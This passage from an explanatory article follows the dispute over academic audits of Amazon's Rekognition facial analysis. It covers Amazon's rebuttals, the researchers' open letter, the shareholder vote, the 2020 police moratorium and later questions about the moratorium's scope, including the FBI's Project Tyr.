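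Wood also did not say how many true matches the software would miss at that setting. A high enough threshold will eliminate false matches for almost any software, but the software is of little use to police if it also rejects the true matches. He did not give the demographic make-up of the photographs either. This matters because false matches are most likely between people of the same age, sex and race, and many comparisons in a varied dataset are between people who look nothing alike.

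### Sharing data and offers to collaborate

Wood wrote that Raji and Buolamwini had not shared the confidence levels they used and had neither acknowledged nor accepted Amazon's offers to work together. Punke accused outside groups of refusing to publish their "training data and testing parameters". Raji and Buolamwini had no training data to publish, because they had used the PPB to test products that the companies had already trained.

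Wood asked about a confidence threshold, but the researchers had used none and had disclosed that they counted every answer. According to the letter, the data was available under licence, and companies that could not license it, including IBM and Microsoft, had produced comparable results by following the instructions in *Gender Shades*, so Amazon could have done the same.

Punke had a point about access to the images, since a licence is more restrictive than open publication. Raji and Buolamwini had good reason to withhold the PPB before the August 2018 test, because this made it harder for companies to fit their software to it. Once the results were out, giving Amazon the exact images would have made it easier to settle the dispute. Amazon could also have released its own 12,000 images, or at least the error rates.

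The complaint about collaboration is harder to assess because Wood gave no dates or details of the offers. Even if the researchers ignored them, Rekognition still mislabelled the same number of faces. It would matter if the researchers had refused to look at a mistake Amazon had found in the procedure, but neither post described one that would explain the 31%.

Punke proposed five guidelines for future legislation. Users of facial recognition should obey existing law, including civil rights law. Police should have a person review matches, use a 99% threshold and publish reports on their use of the technology. Businesses and public bodies should put up notices where they combine facial recognition with video surveillance. Punke did not propose raising Rekognition's default threshold, which was much lower.

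## The researchers' letter and what became of police sales

The researchers who defended the audit published their letter, *On Recent Research Auditing Commercial Facial Analysis Technology*, on Medium. The press reported it on 3 April 2019. The signatories answered Wood and Punke on the technical points and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police until laws and safeguards were in place.

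### Who signed

Bengio, the best-known signatory, had won the Turing Award a week earlier. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology who also signed, had been a principal scientist at AWS. Low (2019), in *Why AI Experts From Google, Facebook, Microsoft Urge Amazon To Stop Selling*, reposted a New York Times report that named several other signatories, including Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Andrea Frome of Google, and Georgia Gkioxari of Facebook. GeekWire reported that Hal Daumé III of Microsoft Research also signed.

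The New York Times reported "at least 25" signatories, and Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner* gave 26. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* later put the number at around 45, probably because more people had signed since the first reports.

Some signatories had an interest in the outcome. Google and Microsoft competed with AWS in cloud computing, and Bengio was an adviser to Microsoft. Gebru had co-written *Gender Shades*, so she was partly defending her own method. Microsoft had not ruled out police customers. Its president, Brad Smith, had said in February that the company had taken part in the US law enforcement market but had turned down some sales. These ties matter little for the letter's technical arguments, which readers could check themselves, but they matter more for its demand that Amazon stop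 selling to police, because only Amazon would have lost sales.

### The case for stopping sales

The signatories first objected that there were "no laws or required standards" to keep police use of Rekognition from infringing civil liberties. Amazon also had not disclosed who its customers were or how error rates varied by combinations of traits such as skin type and gender, according to the passages quoted in BGR's *AI Researchers Scold Amazon For Selling Flawed Face-Recognition Tech To The Police*. Outsiders therefore could not confirm that police were using the software properly. Amazon had said it knew of no misuse by police, but the signatories replied that this meant little when no law provided for audits, according to The Verge's *AI researchers tell Amazon to stop selling ‘flawed’ facial recognition*.

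They also doubted that officers would catch the software's mistakes. People tend to trust automated answers too much, which is known as automation bias, and an officer who sees a match may stop looking for other evidence too early. If the software also makes more mistakes on some groups, members of those groups are more likely to be wrongly suspected. NIST's results on false matches, published later in 2019, supported this last point better than the audit did.

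Punke had written that Amazon supported legislation to prevent its products from infringing civil liberties. The signatories called on the company to stop selling the software to police "as such legislation and safeguards are not in place". They were in effect arguing that if Amazon believed the public needed this protection, it should not sell the software until the protection existed.

Punke could have answered that new laws would be useful but existing ones were good enough in the meantime, just as a carmaker can support stricter safety rules and go on selling cars. To justify a halt, the signatories also needed to show that police use would probably do more harm than good until the new laws arrived. That was hard to show for Rekognition, because the secrecy they objected to would have hidden both the harms and the benefits. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the company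 selling the software or the people asking it to stop should have to produce the evidence.

Amazon and its customers in Washington County relied on human review and existing law. The company told police that a person should make the decision and treat a match as one piece of evidence among many. Its acceptable use policy barred customers from using its services to break the law.

Existing law applied, since an arrest that violates someone's civil rights is illegal whether or not software suggested the suspect. But people can't challenge how police used the software unless they know police used it. According to Low's repost, Amazon had declined to disclose how police or intelligence agencies used Rekognition, or whether it placed any restrictions on them. Human review was also a weaker safeguard than Amazon suggested, given that Washington County used no threshold.

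The signatories emphasised different things. Anandkumar, who by then also directed research at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Quartz (*AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*) that the letter's technical content had convinced her to sign. She wanted researchers to work out how to evaluate such systems first, so that regulation could be effective without holding back research. Bengio told Bloomberg that he hoped for government rules under which "the best-behaving companies are not at a disadvantage". The letter's demand was limited in this respect, because if Amazon had stopped alone, police could have bought similar software from NEC, Idemia or another supplier.

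Amazon declined to comment on the day the letter made the news. A spokeswoman later again cited the software update and Amazon's own tests, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology*. Amazon also told The Verge that its critics' evaluations were "misleading". These replies were about accuracy, not the argument about missing laws.

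### The shareholder vote and the hearing in Congress

The day after the letter made the news, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ruled that Amazon had to let its shareholders vote on a proposal to stop selling Rekognition to governments. Shareholders voted at the annual meeting on 22 May 2019. They rejected both that proposal and a second one calling for a study of the software's risks, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Amazon shareholders vote down facial recognition, climate change proposals* (2019).

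The proposed ban received 2.4% of the votes and the proposed study 27.5% (Dastin, 2019, *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote*). Amazon's board had opposed both, and Bezos controlled 16% of the voting rights. If he voted against both, the ban won only about 3% of the other votes and the study roughly a third. Many investors evidently wanted to know more about the risks without giving up the sales. A similar resolution received 31.9% in 2020, according to the investor network PRI.

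On the day of the 2019 vote, Buolamwini testified before the House oversight committee. She cited the researchers' letter and asked Congress for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition and facial analysis until regulations were in place. The moratorium would have applied to software from any company, which would have avoided the problem of Amazon stopping alone. Buolamwini also argued that voluntary measures had failed. She had helped launch a pledge for companies that sold face software, which included a commitment to address harmful bias, but very few had signed.

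Buolamwini's testimony included cases of people whom facial recognition had misidentified. One was Amara Majeed, a Brown University student who received death threats after the authorities wrongly named her as a suspect in the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka. Buolamwini also cited South Wales Police, which had reported that 91% of its system's matches were wrong. She did not attribute either example to Rekognition, and she pointed out that US police departments did not publish comparable figures. She asked Congress to protect researchers who test commercial systems for bias, because some of their methods might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law.

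### Why Amazon stopped in June 2020

Amazon kept selling to police for another year. On 25 May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against police violence spread across the country. On 8 June, IBM told Congress that it was leaving the facial recognition business. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology. Microsoft's Smith said the next day that his company would not sell the technology to police until there was a national law, according to Michigan Public (2020).

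Amazon wrote in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that Congress appeared ready to regulate the technology and that a year might give Congress enough time to do so. Democrats had just introduced a police reform bill that would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition and banned its use with body-worn cameras. The Nation Thailand's *Amazon bans police use of its facial-recognition technology for a year* (2020) pointed out that Amazon did not mention Floyd or the protests.

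Amazon's stated reason does not fully explain the timing. Amazon had not paused sales when senators proposed a bill on facial recognition in early 2019, or when the House held its hearing that May. It had resisted the researchers' letter for 14 months and the civil rights campaign for two years, but it changed course 16 days after George Floyd's murder. The protests and the political response to them were almost certainly the immediate cause. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts similarly says that Amazon and Microsoft rebuffed the ACLU until the protests became too large to ignore. Mutale Nkonde, an AI policy adviser quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The two-year fight to stop Amazon from selling face recognition* (2020), put more weight on IBM, arguing that its letter, sent while Congress was considering police reform, had put Amazon "in political danger".

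The audits may still have helped make facial recognition part of the response to a killing that did not involve the technology. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* called Buolamwini and Raji's research instrumental in revealing the software's bias, and Fast Company's *Joy Buolamwini* (2020) credited her with laying the groundwork for the companies' decisions. Neither gives evidence of how Amazon made its decision. The audits' influence more plausibly came through IBM, because both audits had covered its software and it had worked with Buolamwini on the results. But the ACLU's test, in which Rekognition falsely matched members of Congress, was also well known by then, and it concerned the function that police used.

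The letter's separate effect is harder to identify. Amazon did roughly what the signatories had asked, which was to stop selling Rekognition to police until Congress acted, but Buolamwini and others had made similar requests. In its 2022 proxy statement, a document for shareholders, Amazon linked its measures on Rekognition to discussions with researchers, academics, customers, policymakers and civil society groups. The company was defending its record to investors, so the statement is weak evidence that any one of those groups changed Amazon's mind.

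Critics welcomed the pause but did not think it went far enough. According to Vanian (2020), in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, Nicole Ozer of the ACLU said the threat to civil rights would not disappear in a year. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future called the announcement a public relations stunt. Greer expected Amazon to spend the year making the software more accurate, and therefore better at surveillance, while lobbying for weak rules.

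### What the moratorium covers

The announcement was two paragraphs long and left the scope unclear. It made exceptions for organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children. Courthouse News (2020) reported that the announcement did not mention federal agencies and that Amazon did not answer questions about them.

The moratorium in Amazon's contract terms covered only criminal investigations, a limit that was not in its public announcement. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, archived copies of the terms did not mention a moratorium on 24 June 2020 but included one by 26 June. Amazon has since said that the moratorium it imposed in June 2020 had this narrower scope.

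On 18 May 2021, Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice. It gave no reason, according to the Associated Press. More than 20 organisations had begun a new campaign for a permanent ban a week earlier, and Fight for the Future claimed the extension as a victory in *Breaking news* (2021). The year Amazon had given Congress was almost over, and the police reform bill had not become law.

The 11 May 2026 version of AWS's service terms still included the moratorium. It bars police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature, a form of facial recognition, in criminal investigations, except to identify or find missing people. It does not cover facial analysis, so a police department could still use Rekognition to classify people's gender, the task that the audit had tested. The terms give no end date and do not make the moratorium depend on a new law.

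Separate rules apply to any "law enforcement agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before taking any action that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must publish a description of how it uses facial recognition. Except in emergencies, it also needs an independent review, such as a court order, before tracking a particular person over time. These rules resemble Punke's guidelines but omit his 99% threshold.

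It is unclear how the rules fit with the moratorium. Amazon defines a law enforcement agency broadly enough to include the FBI, but the moratorium applies to "police departments", which the terms do not define. Federal agencies may be allowed to use face comparison in criminal investigations if they follow the rules. Or the rules may be partly left over from before the moratorium, since Amazon told shareholders that it had begun revising them in early 2020.

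This ambiguity mattered in January 2024, when the news site FedScoop found Rekognition in a Justice Department list of AI projects. The FBI was customising the software under the name Project Tyr to find images and videos containing "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information". The FBI had yet to decide with AWS where the training data would come from, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon of 2 minds with law enforcement deals*. The campaign group S.T.O.P. accused Amazon of breaking the moratorium.

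The published description does not establish that the FBI's use of Rekognition involved analysing faces. Rekognition can detect objects such as guns without analysing faces, and customers need separate permissions for the two functions. But the "identifying information" mentioned in the description could include faces, and the FBI declined to comment. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies and whether the company had restricted the FBI's access to the face functions. A spokesperson answered neither question, saying instead that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation and that it was false to suggest Amazon had relaxed the moratorium. The spokesperson also said that Amazon still wanted governments to regulate facial recognition.

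Later that year, Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleged in a British lawsuit that the company had broken its promise by selling facial recognition to UK police. Amazon denied letting police use face comparison, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Outsiders can do little to check such claims, because Amazon writes the terms and decides whether a customer has violated them.
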